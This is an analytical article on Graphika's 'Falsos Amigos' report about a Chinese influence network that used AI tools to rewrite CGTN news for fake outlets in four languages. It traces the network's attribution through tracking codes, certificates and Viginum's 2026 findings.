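# "Falsos Amigos": Graphika's 2025 report on AI-rewritten Chinese state news

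## CGTN and earlier networks of fake news sites

*Falsos Amigos*, an August 2025 report by the American research company Graphika, describes 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that posed as independent news outlets in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their articles came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, and the operators almost certainly used AI tools to summarise and translate them. Graphika could not identify the operators. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* reports that in June 2026 the French government agency Viginum traced the network to CGTN itself.

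### The broadcaster

CGTN (China Global Television Network) is the international arm of China Central Television (CCTV), the national state broadcaster. According to EU DisinfoLab's *French-Language Chinese State Media* (2020), CCTV owns and operates the CGTN channels, which come under the State Council, China's cabinet, and are formally affiliated with the Communist Party. Since 2018 CGTN has also counted as a subsidiary of China Media Group, a merger of CCTV with the country's domestic and international radio services. EU DisinfoLab states that the party directs the state media and uses them to communicate abroad.

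CGTN does most of this work openly. CCTV began broadcasting in French and Spanish in 2004, on a single channel, and CGTN's French channel replaced CCTV's in 2016. The menu on a news page from October 2026, CGTN's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026), lists 43 languages, including all four that the network used. CGTN was already available in French and Spanish under its own name, so a lack of output in those languages can't have been the reason for building separate French and Spanish sites.

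CGTN's French website drew few visitors. EU DisinfoLab put its traffic at 65,000 visits in July 2020, down from a peak of 110,000 that April. Chinese state outlets' French-language social media accounts had very large followings but got very little reaction from them. A few Facebook posts did far better than the rest, which made EU DisinfoLab suspect artificial promotion, though it could not prove it.

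### Why publish under another name

Information laundering means republishing material so that its original source is hidden or hard to notice. The text may be accurate, but the name at the top of the page misleads readers about where it came from.

A state broadcaster might want this for a few reasons. One is that platforms have treated state media differently from other publishers. Twitter stopped taking advertisements from state outlets after Chinese ones paid to promote misleading tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and for some years it labelled state outlets' accounts. An outlet that nobody recognises as Chinese avoids both measures. But this can only be part of the explanation. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's still a challenge to spot Chinese state media social accounts*, Twitter dropped its label for government-funded media in April 2023. That was well over a year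 before most of the sites in Graphika's report existed, yet the network still opened accounts on the platform, by then called X.

The main appeal of fake news sites is probably credibility. *China taps into AI to ramp up fake-news campaign amid U.S. election* (Tang and Klepper, 2024) cites Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who says Beijing looks for foreign voices, real or invented, because they make a message more believable. It also reports that the cybersecurity firm Logically found 1,200 websites that had carried stories from Russian or Chinese state media. China does not own those sites, so the count shows how widely state content spreads but is little evidence of covert control. Logically's analyst Alex Nelson thought it fairly likely that such articles could influence American readers who did not know where they came from. The Chinese embassy in Washington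 said it was malicious speculation to allege that China spreads its views through such sites.

All of these are outsiders' inferences about motive, and they fit the earlier cases unevenly.

### Fake outlets from 2022 to 2024

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public while concealing who is behind it. Chinese operations built on fake news sites became widely known in August 2022, when Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra (2022), of the American cybersecurity company Mandiant, published *Pro-PRC “HaiEnergy” Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm*. It described 72 sites in 11 languages that presented themselves as independent outlets from different parts of the world. Nearly all used a Chinese-language page template, and all loaded images and videos from one server registered by Shanghai Haixun Technology, a Chinese public relations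 firm. Haixun sold packages of "positive energy", a phrase that in Chinese politics means flattering coverage of the party and the government.

This evidence ties the sites to Haixun's equipment but does not establish that Haixun wrote or ordered the material. Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra left open whether the firm knew about the campaign, which they named HaiEnergy. The operators ran the same articles on many sites at once. They took some from Chinese and Russian state media and put the names of invented authors on others. They also circulated letters meant to discredit Adrian Zenz, a German anthropologist who writes about the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Mandiant suspected the letters were forged because they contained obvious grammatical errors and typos. Mandiant reported no use of AI.

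A few months later, in February 2023, Graphika described a different kind of operation, one that used AI. Its study, which the Hong Kong news site HKFP covered, examined two videos from a fictitious broadcaster called Wolf News. Graphika judged that the makers had almost certainly generated the presenters with software from Synthesia, a London company that sells digital avatars for video. One presenter criticised American inaction over gun violence, while the other spoke about the importance of cooperation between China and the United States.

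Graphika found the videos while tracking Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation that floods social media with low-quality posts and that Google calls Dragonbridge. There were no websites to trace in this case, and Graphika attributed the videos to actors aligned with the Chinese state. Graphika's Jack Stubbs said the company had never before seen a state-aligned operation use AI video of an invented person for deceptive political content. He also thought the results were much like the rest of Spamouflage's output, despite the expensive-looking technology. AI generated the faces, but it is unclear from HKFP's account who or what wrote the scripts. More than a year later, Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, still found growing use of AI and hardly any engagement from users.

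The closest forerunner of the network in *Falsos Amigos* is PAPERWALL, a group of at least 123 websites that imitated local news outlets in 30 countries. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, mapped the sites in *PAPERWALL* (2024) and attributed them to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen. South Korea's cyber security agency had already named Haimai, mainly because the firm advertised placements on the sites. Citizen Lab considered that evidence too weak, since at least three other companies were selling placements on the same sites. It relied instead on a Google AdSense number, which identifies an account that collects advertising income. The same number appeared in the code of the two earliest PAPERWALL sites and of Haimai's official website.

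Most of the text on PAPERWALL's sites was stolen. One site, Eiffel Post, copied articles word for word from the French newspaper *Le Parisien*. The operators also posted commercial press releases, many about cryptocurrency, and anonymous attacks on critics of Beijing, which tended to disappear after a while. Much of this came from Times Newswire, a supposed press release service whose owner nobody has identified. The sites also carried material from state media, including CGTN, and 95 of them linked to CGTN.

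The sites published so much (one London-themed site had 5,200 pages by November 2023) that Citizen Lab thought the copying was automated. A simple script is enough for that, and Citizen Lab did not report any use of AI. The operators usually left CGTN's articles in English, whatever the site's language. Alaphilippe (2024), who examined the Belgian and Luxembourg sites for EU DisinfoLab, found Dutch and Luxembourgish news next to an English section that promoted Chinese companies and CGTN. A Flemish reader would have noticed the change of language at once. Alaphilippe took it as a sign that the operators were making little effort to reach local people with this material, and suggested that they wanted the links to improve search rankings. Cheap machine translation, if good enough to pass as local writing, would remove the language mismatch.

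In November 2024 Google grouped these cases under the name GlassBridge, which covers four companies: Haixun, Haimai, Shenzhen Bowen Media and a fourth that Google calls Durinbridge. The Record's *Google takes down fake news sites, wire services* reports that Google had blocked more than 1,000 of their sites from Google News and its Discover feed since 2022. The sites republished articles from *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, or ran pieces on Beijing's usual themes, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. Google could not establish who had commissioned the work. The article mentions AI-written news sites only as a wider trend and reports no finding by Google that the four companies used AI.

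Researchers disagree about how tightly these networks are controlled. Google's analysts believed that the companies took instructions from a single unidentified customer. Charon (2025), in *Baybridge. Anatomy of a chinese information influence ecosystem*, a study for the French defence ministry's research institute, sees a looser arrangement in which local firms act largely independently. Haixun and Haimai sell 104 identical packages aimed at foreign audiences, which points to shared infrastructure. But both are mainly domestic marketing companies, and foreign packages make up about 3% of Haimai's catalogue and less than 2% of Haixun's. Charon judges their foreign work remarkably ineffective, with poor translations and no editorial control, and asks whether some of the people involved care more about fees than influence.

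A later investigation gives that suspicion some support. Graphika's *Glass Onion* links a further 43 domains to 30 Chinese companies, and finds that the likely clients often advertised the resulting articles inside China as proof that influential foreign media had written about them. If a client in China is the real audience, a site can serve its purpose without foreign readers, which makes the small audiences of these networks harder to interpret. PAPERWALL's better-known English-language sites drew about 50 visitors a day, which is too few if the aim was to persuade Europeans but perhaps adequate if it was to earn money from clients.

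### Covert accounts aimed at Latin America

Spanish-speaking readers were already a target before 2025. PAPERWALL included five sites for Spain and 15 for Latin America, seven of them for Brazil. Its operators registered the Latin American sites in early 2023.

In July 2023 MIT Technology Review reported on a smaller case with closer links to state media. Sandra Quincoses of the cybersecurity firm Nisos had found three Twitter accounts that posted in Spanish for readers in Paraguay, Chile and Costa Rica. They appeared to belong to Chinese-language newspapers in those countries, all subsidiaries of one Chinese community newspaper in Brazil. The accounts often posted uncredited articles from China News Service, a state news agency that belongs to the Communist Party's United Front Work Department. Sometimes they credited an account affiliated with the state broadcaster by name but left out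 the @ sign, so the software researchers use to map connections between accounts did not register the link.

Most of the content was harmless, including posts about Chinese culture, viral videos and, every few days, a panda. Two of the three accounts had fewer than ten followers, and the third had about 80, some of them Chinese diplomats. Some evidence suggests that China News Service ran the accounts, but it is not conclusive. The agency worked closely with the newspapers, and one of its subsidiaries had built the parent company's mobile app. The agency had also advertised for a social media manager whose duties would include "covert accounts on overseas social platforms".

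### Graphika and its likelihood scale

Graphika sells analysis of online activity to companies and public bodies. It works from what it calls open-source intelligence, meaning information that an outsider can obtain: domain registration records, the source code of web pages, social media posts and the details that platforms publish about pages and advertisers. Graphika has a commercial interest in finding influence operations, which is a reason to look at its evidence as well as its conclusions. Other investigators can look up most of the same records to check that evidence. But as a private firm, Graphika cannot compel a hosting company to reveal who paid for a server, so an operator who leaves no public trace will stay anonymous.

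Because such evidence rarely proves anything outright, Graphika attaches fixed meanings to its words of probability:

| Graphika's term | Probability that the claim is correct |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Real chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 95–99% |

A claim that Graphika calls "likely" can have up to a 45% chance of being wrong. When the company has too little information to place a claim on its scale, it may write that the evidence "suggests" something. The percentages are analysts' judgements, and *Falsos Amigos* gives no calculation behind them.

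## How the network rewrote CGTN articles, December 2024 to August 2025

### The websites and their accounts

The operators registered ten of the network's eleven domains in two short bursts, seven between 5 and 7 December 2024 and three on 13 and 14 March 2025. They registered some almost at the same time, such as newsamigo.net, which came 15 seconds after amigonews.net. The eleventh domain, videostory.com, dates from 2000 and changed hands several times. The network's articles there appeared on a subdomain, news.videostory.com.

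Graphika does not list the sites by language. The third column below therefore gathers the clues from its captions, screenshots and excerpts of code.

| Site | Registered | Clues to language and readers | Social media accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| myglobalnews.net | 5 December 2024 | None beyond the name | None |
| khabarasia.com | 5 December 2024 | English on X; instructions for an Asian-themed logo | Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Threads, X |
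| mynewspaper.net | 5 December 2024 | Instructions for a logo for young people | None |
| namasteheadlines.com | 6 December 2024 | Instructions for a logo for South Asian readers | None |
| newspaperamigo.com | 6 December 2024 | None beyond the name | Facebook, Mastodon, X |
| amigonews.net | 7 December 2024 | None beyond the name | None |
| newsamigo.net | 7 December 2024 | Apparently Spanish on X; instructions for a logo for young people | Facebook, X |
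| actumeridien.com | 13 March 2025 | French | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, X |
| soleilactu.com | 13 March 2025 | French name, no articles | None |
| vietworldnow.com | 14 March 2025 | Vietnamese name on Facebook | Facebook, X |
| videostory.com | 2000 | None beyond the name | None of its own; shared KhabarAsia's X account |

Ten of the 11 domains carried articles. The other, soleilactu.com, held only an unused WordPress website template with a single "Hello world!" post. The operators registered it three minutes after actumeridien.com, so they may have planned a second French site and then dropped it.

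The 16 social media accounts belonged to just five of the sites. Five were on Facebook, five on X, and two each on Instagram, Mastodon and Threads. The operators created the Facebook pages between February and April 2025, some weeks after the first domains. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets with "friendly voices". Four of the Facebook pages posted identical content. The fifth, News Amigo, never posted anything, but an X account with the same name and picture shared articles.

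*Falsos Amigos* is Spanish for "false friends", the linguistic term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, such as the Spanish *embarazada* (pregnant) and the English "embarrassed". Graphika does not explain the title, but it presumably plays on the three domains that contain the word "amigo".

The evidence doesn't support the impression, which the report's title could give, that the network was mainly Spanish. It did publish in Spanish, but it is unclear on how many sites. The best evidence is a group of four X posts that Graphika describes as being in English, French and Spanish. Graphika identifies KhabarAsia's post as English and Actu Méridien's as French, which leaves News Amigo's as the Spanish one. The other two "amigo" sites may also have been in Spanish, but their names are weak evidence, since "Newspaperamigo" is half English.

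The names aimed at South Asia are also misleading. *Khabar* means "news" in Hindi and Urdu, and *namaste* is a greeting, but the network published in neither language, so any articles meant for South Asian readers were in English.

### One article in ten versions

Graphika found that the sites' articles generally had the same date and time as the CGTN originals. For example, CGTN published an article in English at 4:30 a.m. Beijing time on 26 June 2025, and all ten active sites carried a version of it in English, French, Spanish or Vietnamese. Their source code gave the time of publication as 8:30 p.m. GMT on 25 June, which is the same moment.

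Nobody could have written ten versions in four languages by hand within a minute. But the time in a page's code may not be when the page went online, because publishing software usually lets an operator enter any date. A program that collected CGTN's articles could have copied the time along with the text, and the ten versions may have gone up minutes or hours later. Alternatively, the operators may have had the text before CGTN published it, which would have required access to the broadcaster's systems. The timestamps alone don't show which happened, but both explanations involve a largely automatic process.

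The operators appear to have started from an English article, used an AI tool to summarize or translate it, and published the result on a site as if the site's own staff had written it. Facebook pages then posted links to the articles and paid to promote some of them. Nobody outside the operation knows whether a person read the texts before they went online.

Oddly, the operators always started from English, when they could have copied finished articles from CGTN's French and Spanish services. A single English source would have been easier to automate, since one program could supply every site. It would also have made the French and Spanish versions harder to match with anything CGTN had published.

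Graphika is inconsistent about how many of the articles were translations. It says in its description of the network's behaviour that the network usually published AI-written summaries in all four languages, and translations only "on rare occasions". But it says in its description of the content that the French, Spanish and Vietnamese articles were "often" translations, while the English ones were summaries. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if most of the sites were in English, because translations could then be a small share of the total and still be common in the other three languages. Graphika gives no counts, so the proportions are unknown. The safest reading is that the English sites carried summaries and the others carried a mixture.

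Graphika thinks the English summaries were probably meant to disguise where the articles came from. If an English site had copied CGTN's English text, anyone could have found the original by searching for a sentence from it. A summary in new words prevents this. A plain translation into Vietnamese also defeats that search, so the operators had less reason to rewrite the Vietnamese articles. That would explain the pattern in the second of Graphika's descriptions.

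The operators translated articles with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that produce text, and in rare cases with ordinary machine translation. Unlike a conventional translation program, an LLM can also shorten a text or change its tone while translating it, if the user asks. Both methods were an improvement on PAPERWALL, whose CGTN articles were mostly untranslated.

### Evidence of AI use

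Graphika is almost certain that the network used AI, but calls it only very likely that AI helped produce most of the texts. This difference is reasonable because a few glaring examples can establish that the operators used AI at all, but provide little evidence about the articles without obvious signs of it.

The strongest evidence of AI use concerns the logos. The source code of four sites (News Amigo, KhabarAsia, mynewspaper.net and namasteheadlines.com) mentioned DALL-E, an image generator from the American company OpenAI, and contained parts of the prompts, the written instructions given to the tool. On News Amigo, the address of an image file included a request for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". The network probably published these prompts by accident. DALL-E images downloaded from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used to have file names made up of the tool's name,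 the date and the first words of the prompt, so anyone who uploaded a file without renaming it also published those words.

These leftovers are much better evidence of AI use than writing style, because they show which tool was used and what somebody asked it to make. It is hard to see why a human designer would label a logo with a DALL-E prompt, or why anyone would plant one on an obscure news site. Style is more ambiguous because LLMs are trained on human writing, and people were opening articles with "In today's fast-paced world" long before ChatGPT.

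The prompts are about pictures, so they prove almost nothing about who or what wrote the articles, which is the more important question. To answer it, Graphika relies on the text of the articles.

"Falsos Amigos" notes that the summaries used flowery expressions such as "lighting up the path", and that some were full of emojis. Others began with phrases unsuited to news, including "In a dynamic press briefing". None of this proves on its own that AI wrote them. A junior writer told to sound young and cheerful, or someone writing in a second language, might produce something similar. The same mannerisms across ten sites that all claimed to be separate outlets would be more surprising, though one person writing for all of them would also explain that.

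Some articles ended by describing their intended readers, for example "For young global citizens and business innovators". Another was addressed to "tech-savvy and socially conscious young professionals across South and Southeast Asia". Journalists seldom end news reports this way. Most likely, the operators told an LLM which audience to write for and the model repeated the description in its answer. This is an inference, since no prompt for an article has come to light, but it explains the wording better than a human author would.

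Each article linked to its source, so readers could also compare the summaries with the originals. CGTN's English news reports are mostly written in plain news-agency style. If a summary of one had emojis and a dazzling opening sentence, they must have been added during the rewriting.

Graphika does not say which LLM the operators used. The DALL-E logos make ChatGPT plausible but don't establish that it was used, because people often use different companies' tools for pictures and text. Later evidence supports the conclusion that the operators used AI. Domino Theory reports that Viginum found unusually little variation in sentence length and punctuation on Actu Méridien, and that an administrator of the site had published projects for connecting websites to LLMs. The administrator's projects are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judgement of style.

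### The intended readers

The languages, site names, logo prompts and closing lines hint at the operators' intended audiences. Graphika concludes that they targeted several, including young people in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. Fulde-Hardy and Block (2025) particularly emphasized the young in *Ask an Expert*, a webinar about the findings. Analyst Margot Fulde-Hardy wrote *Falsos Amigos*.

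There is good evidence that the network targeted young readers. The prompts on mynewspaper.net and News Amigo included the phrases "youthful global design" and "children aged 8-16", and the closing lines repeatedly mentioned young readers. The evidence that it targeted particular regions is less consistent. A logo prompt and a closing line both mentioned South Asia. The evidence for Africa is weaker, because the French site could have been for African readers, but the language alone would fit France or Belgium just as well.

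The reference to children comes from an instruction for a logo, so it describes the people the logo should appeal to and may not describe the articles' intended readers. The articles Graphika describes are about tariffs, diplomacy and financial markets, which few ten-year-olds would probably read, and there is no sign that the operators chose different stories for children. They may have planned a children's news site and then changed their minds, or they may have typed in an age range without much thought.

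The operators did little to tailor their choice of stories to different audiences. The sites and accounts shared identical headlines and images in several languages. Tone, style and the final sentence varied, but readers in Mumbai and Lyon would have got largely the same news. LLMs make it easy to adapt tone and style in this way. An editor who wanted to interest Vietnamese readers would normally look for Vietnamese stories, which takes knowledge of the country, whereas instructing a model to write for young Asians takes a few seconds.

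### Topics and slant

The network covered international news, including American tariffs, the war in Ukraine and tensions between Iran and Israel. The sites also had a section on China, with reports on its diplomacy in Central Asia, in Africa and at the United Nations. Graphika describes the content as mainly pro-China and anti-West.

One article, for example, claimed that investors had lost confidence in American markets and were turning to Europe and Asia. KhabarAsia's Facebook page presented China as an active diplomatic partner during its June 2025 summit with Central Asian countries in Astana, Kazakhstan. Newspaperamigo's page promoted "one country, two systems" for Taiwan. Under this formula, which Beijing already applies to Hong Kong, Taiwan would accept Chinese sovereignty and keep a separate economic and social system.

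"Anti-West" may be slightly too broad a label. The negative examples concern the United States, and the article about investors portrays Europe rather favorably. French and Spanish readers would probably accept the message that America is unreliable and China is a constructive partner more readily than an attack on the West as a whole.

The original of one article shows how the slant worked. Actu Méridien published a French translation of CGTN's *Los Angeles protests* (2025), a 12 June article about President Trump's decision to send troops to the city during demonstrations against his immigration policy. Much of the CGTN article is ordinary reporting. It says that 700 Marines were to join up to 4,000 members of the National Guard, a reserve force, and that California was asking a federal judge to keep the troops out of law enforcement.

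The bias lies in the choice of commentators. CGTN quotes or paraphrases three academics, two at institutions in Beijing and one at an American university, and all three are critical. They say the deployment could deepen social divisions, the conflict is worsening party polarisation, and the legal grounds are doubtful. One adds that Trump was using the crisis to distract from inflation caused by his tariffs. The article includes only one sentence in Trump's defence and cites no expert who supports him. American newspapers published many of the same criticisms that week, so a French reader would have had little reason to suspect that the article came from a foreign state broadcaster.

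Graphika gives no example of the AI tools adding invented facts or making CGTN's line harsher. The slant was already in the source articles, and the rewriting mostly changed how they were presented. The most important detail it left out was the publisher's name.

### The links to CGTN

The operators hid CGTN's name poorly. Every article on the ten active sites ended with a box headed "Reference(s)" that linked directly to the CGTN original. Graphika found no other sources in these boxes. Some thumbnails next to headlines also showed the CGTN logo that the broadcaster uses on its official X account.

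This doesn't fit well with the view that the network existed to hide where its articles came from. Graphika says only that concealment was the "likely" purpose of the AI rewriting, which leaves considerable doubt. The operators may instead have mainly wanted CGTN's material in a livelier style for younger readers, and not cared much whether anyone traced it.

A "reference" box with a link to CGTN at the bottom of a page is a weak form of disclosure. The word "reference" suggests that a journalist consulted CGTN among other sources, when the whole article came from there. Someone who saw only a headline on Facebook, under the name Actu Méridien, would not have seen the box. A reader who clicked the link would have learned where the story came from but not who ran the site. Outlets all over the world cite state broadcasters without belonging to them, so the box may even have made the sites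 look more like normal news organisations.

Carelessness could also explain why every article pointed back to CGTN. The optional plural in "Reference(s)" looks like part of a template that software filled in automatically, whatever the number of sources. Whoever ran the Twitter accounts that Nisos found was careful enough to leave out the @ sign, but the people who ran this network left DALL-E prompts in their code and another organisation's logo on their pictures. They may not have noticed the references either.

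## Who ran the network: from Graphika's clues to Viginum's attribution in June 2026

The reference boxes showed where the articles came from, but anybody can copy a public article and link to it. To find out who ran the sites, investigators had to show that the 11 domains belonged together and then connect the group to a person or an organisation. In 2025, Graphika linked the domains to each other quite convincingly, but made only partial progress in identifying who was behind them.

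### The codes and the certificate

Many websites contain small pieces of code from advertising companies. A Google tag sends information about visits to the Google account of whoever runs the site. Advertisers use Google Ads code and the Meta Pixel to measure whether their ads on Google or Facebook bring in readers. Each piece of code includes an identifier for a particular account. Visitors don't normally see the identifier, but anyone can find it in the page's source code.

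Graphika found such identifiers on ten of the sites, and four of the identifiers appeared on more than one site. The table also includes a security certificate that eight domains shared.

| What the sites shared | Identifier | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Google tag | GT-TXH729MF | vietworldnow.com, mynewspaper.net, news.videostory.com |
| Google Ads code | AW-3146977301 | vietworldnow.com, actumeridien.com |
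| Meta Pixel | 1192716395608914 | vietworldnow.com, newspaperamigo.com |
| Google tag | GT-TQDG89XZ | newspaperamigo.com, newsamigo.net |
| Certificate | Hash beginning 8776e583 | newspaperamigo.com, newsamigo.net, mynewspaper.net, soleilactu.com, amigonews.net, namasteheadlines.com, khabarasia.com, myglobalnews.net |

Vietworldnow.com shares a Google tag with mynewspaper.net and news.videostory.com, a Google Ads code with actumeridien.com, and a Meta Pixel with newspaperamigo.com. Newspaperamigo.com shares a different Google tag with newsamigo.net. These codes connect six sites, although some, such as actumeridien.com and newsamigo.net, have no code in common.

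The advertising codes don't connect the other five domains to the rest of the network, but a shared SSL certificate does. Four of the five have only codes that appear nowhere else in the network, and soleilactu.com has none. An SSL certificate is a file that a web server sends to a browser to show that it is entitled to use a domain name, so that the two can set up an encrypted connection. Certificates can be compared by their hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from a file. For practical purposes, two files with the same hash are identical. The five domains used the same certificate as newspaperamigo.com, newsamigo.net and mynewspaper.net, which the advertising codes had already tied to the rest.

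One certificate can list many domains, and whoever requests it normally has to show that they control all of them. A certificate that named all eight domains would therefore be strong evidence of a single operator, though some hosting companies put unrelated customers on a shared certificate. Graphika gives the certificate's hash but not the list of domains it covers.

Most of the five have other links to the group. News.videostory.com displayed KhabarAsia's X account as its own. Amigonews.net and soleilactu.com were created within minutes of domains with similar names, and all of the sites except soleilactu.com, which was empty, carried the same CGTN articles. The evidence is probably weakest for myglobalnews.net, which had no social media accounts and no DALL-E prompts in its code, but the shared articles make coincidence hard to believe.

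### Why an advertising code is better evidence than a registrar

Graphika also lists some weaker similarities. The operators bought all 11 domains through the same registrar, Alibaba Cloud, which is part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud sells domain names to so many customers that two sites registered there may have no other connection.

An advertising account belongs to a much smaller group, usually one business or its marketing agency. Putting a stranger's code on a site would also be pointless, since the visitor data would go to the stranger.

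A tracking code can also end up on several sites for innocent reasons. Someone who copies a page from another site may copy its code by accident. But a person who copied vietworldnow.com's pages wholesale would probably have copied all three of its shared codes, and each of the four sites directly connected to it has only one. An agency might also use one account for several clients. This is harder to rule out, but separate clients are unlikely to have all ordered the same CGTN articles in different languages.

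Domino Theory writes that the sites ran on Alibaba's cloud, but Graphika names Alibaba only as their domain registrar. A registrar sells domain names, and its customers can easily run their sites on another company's servers.

Graphika lists the autonomous system numbers for the machines. An autonomous system is a part of the internet controlled by one organisation, often an internet provider or a cloud company. Ten of the domains used number 16509, which belongs to the American company Amazon, and only videostory.com used another, 139341. Amazon therefore seems to have delivered most of the sites to their readers. Alibaba could still have hosted them, because Amazon also sells a service that delivers copies of pages from a server somewhere else, but Graphika's data don't support the claim that the sites ran on Alibaba's machines. Amazon rents computing power to a huge number of businesses,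 so a shared Amazon number is about as weak a link between sites as a shared registrar.

### Graphika's clues to the operator

All the registrants gave locations in China, ten in Beijing and one, for vietworldnow.com, in Hangzhou. Facebook listed managers in China for four of the network's five pages and no location for the fifth.

People can lie about where they are, and a registrant can give a false address. But a forger who wanted to blame China would have had to keep the details consistent across 11 domains and four Facebook pages, and hardly any readers would have looked them up. The larger problem is that the evidence points only to a country. It fits CGTN, but it would equally fit one of the public relations firms behind the earlier networks, or a private business in Beijing that wanted free articles.

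Two other clues came much closer to CGTN. The first was the name of an organisation in one domain's certificate: Global International Video Communications Co., Ltd. Graphika describes this as a state-owned company that CCTV and CGTN set up together in December 2010. (CGTN only took that name at the end of 2016, so the founding partner was presumably CCTV's international service under an earlier name.)

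Graphika doesn't identify the domain, but its table of hashes narrows the possibilities. Eight domains shared one certificate, so if the company's name had been in it, all eight would have displayed the name. The name must therefore have been in the certificate of vietworldnow.com, actumeridien.com or videostory.com, which each had their own. Videostory.com is the obvious guess because the company deals in video. That domain had also moved to Alibaba's registrar in September 2022, more than two years before the rest of the network appeared.

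This clue deserves more weight than Graphika seems to give it. Graphika uses the certificate as evidence that the operators were in China, but doesn't conclude that state media were involved. Before putting an organisation's name in a certificate, a recognised issuer normally checks that the organisation exists and that the applicant controls the domain. If such an issuer produced this certificate, a CCTV subsidiary controlled part of the network, or had done so recently. But anyone can make their own certificate with any name in it, although browsers warn visitors about those. Graphika does not say who issued this one, so the strength of the clue is uncertain.

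The second clue came from Facebook. Some of the network's ads named a beneficiary, the person or organisation on whose behalf an ad runs. In one case the name matched the LinkedIn profile of an employee of CGTN Digital, the broadcaster's online arm. Graphika could not confirm that they were the same person. The match could be a coincidence, since millions of people in China share the most common names. Graphika does not print the name, so outsiders can't judge how rare it is.

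Graphika concluded that the operators were "very likely" in China but that public information was not enough to identify them. A comparison with PAPERWALL helps explain this caution. Citizen Lab had found the same advertising number on PAPERWALL sites and on the official website of the firm it accused. Graphika reports no such match between the network's codes and CGTN's website. The codes tied the sites to each other, and the evidence connecting them to CGTN was one certificate and one name. That was probably enough to call a link to state media "likely", but naming CGTN as the operator would have been a stronger claim.

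### Viginum's investigation

Viginum took that step on 4 June 2026. The agency, whose task is to detect foreign digital interference in French public debate, concentrated on the French site, Actu Méridien. The newspaper *Le Monde* reported the findings that day and mentioned one article in the network that attacked a report by the French public channel France 2 on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang.

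Viginum counted 13 websites, two more than Graphika. HRIC (2026), the monthly digest of the organisation Human Rights in China, also gives 13 and describes the sites as directly linked to CGTN. Viginum calls the operation Fawn Mianju. *Mianju* is Chinese for "mask", and Domino Theory translates the whole name roughly as "mask of the perfect person".

The most important discovery was a login trace on Actu Méridien that identified the site's administrator as a senior project manager at CGTN Digital. The ad beneficiary Graphika found may have worked for the same department, but it is unclear whether they were the same person. If they were, the two findings confirm each other; otherwise, two CGTN Digital employees may have been involved.

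Domino Theory doesn't explain what the trace was. It may have been a user name. WordPress, the publishing software on the empty soleilactu.com, often reveals the user names of people who write for a site to anyone who knows where to look, and people tend to use the same name on several services. This would also explain how Viginum found the administrator's page on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. But this is only a guess, and a user name that somebody else could have chosen is weaker evidence than, say, a company email address.

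The GitHub page held the administrator's projects for connecting websites to LLMs. These projects show that someone on CGTN's staff had the means to produce the articles, though many programmers were building such tools by 2025. The uniform style that Viginum measured in the articles does not help identify who used the AI.

Viginum also found a page on Actu Méridien that was modelled on CGTN's website and that search engines did not list. The page would prove little without the login trace, because anyone can imitate a public website's design. But it is consistent with that trace, since a developer at CGTN might well start a new site from familiar pages.

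An anonymous Viginum analyst also told *Le Monde* that the site ran on several servers, which suggested "an actor with resources". *Le Monde* adds that the operators paid for software to improve the site's search ranking. This evidence of resources is the weakest part of the case, because cloud companies rent multi-server setups to ordinary businesses, and a public relations firm or even a determined individual could have afforded one.

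The most natural reading is that CGTN was involved as an organisation, although showing that one of its employees ran a site does not prove this. The project manager could in theory have built the site in his spare time or as paid work for someone else, but it is difficult to see why he would. He would have had to republish his employer's articles for months in several languages and help pay for advertisements, on sites that showed every reader where the text came from. The company name in the certificate is also easier to explain if the work was official. An internal order or a budget would settle the matter, but neither has come to light.

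Another limit is that the login trace and the hidden page both came from Actu Méridien, where Viginum found an identifiable person. Domino Theory reports no similar discovery on the other 12 sites. Extending the attribution to the rest relies on Graphika's technical work, which had connected the sites but not identified a person. Actu Méridien had the same Google Ads code as vietworldnow.com, which is linked to four more sites and, through the shared certificate, to the remaining five. Viginum's conclusion about the original 11 sites therefore depends partly on the accuracy of Graphika's table.

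### The delay and the matching timestamps

Viginum's investigation is also relevant to why the publication times in the sites' code matched those of CGTN's originals. Either the operators had the articles in advance or their software copied the times.

The newer figures come from ThreatCluster's *France Exposes Pro-Chinese Fake News Network Linked to CGTN* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The network reused some 2,300 of roughly 3,000 CGTN articles within an hour of their publication. The summary should be read with caution because it dates the launch of the sites to June 2025, when they had already been online for months. It also attributes the 3,000 articles to CGTN in one place and appears to attribute them to the operation itself in another.

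The first version, in which the network reused 2,300 of 3,000 CGTN articles, is more plausible. If the network had instead published 3,000 articles and taken 2,300 from CGTN, about 700 would have come from elsewhere, yet Graphika found no source except CGTN in the reference boxes. A program that took everything would have reused all the CGTN articles, not about three quarters of them, so a person or a filter probably selected which ones to use.

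If the rewritten articles appeared some minutes after the originals, the identical times that Graphika saw can't have been the true publication times. The software most likely copied CGTN's timestamps. For example, an article that CGTN published at 8:30 p.m. could have gone online on Actu Méridien at 9:10 p.m. and still had 8:30 p.m. in its code.

This isn't certain. Graphika looked at the sites in the first half of 2025, while ThreatCluster places the reuse of articles in December of that year, and the operators could have changed their system in between. "Within an hour" could also include articles that appeared almost immediately. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the timestamps with an independent record of when the pages first went online, such as the logs of a program that checked the sites every few minutes.

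If the software copied the times, they are not evidence of inside access. Domino Theory mentions that the network's schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, but an outsider could have produced the same match by collecting articles from CGTN's public website, and could also have rewritten them within an hour. The case against CGTN depends on the login trace and the clues that support it, and would be just as strong without the matching times.

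### What happened to the sites

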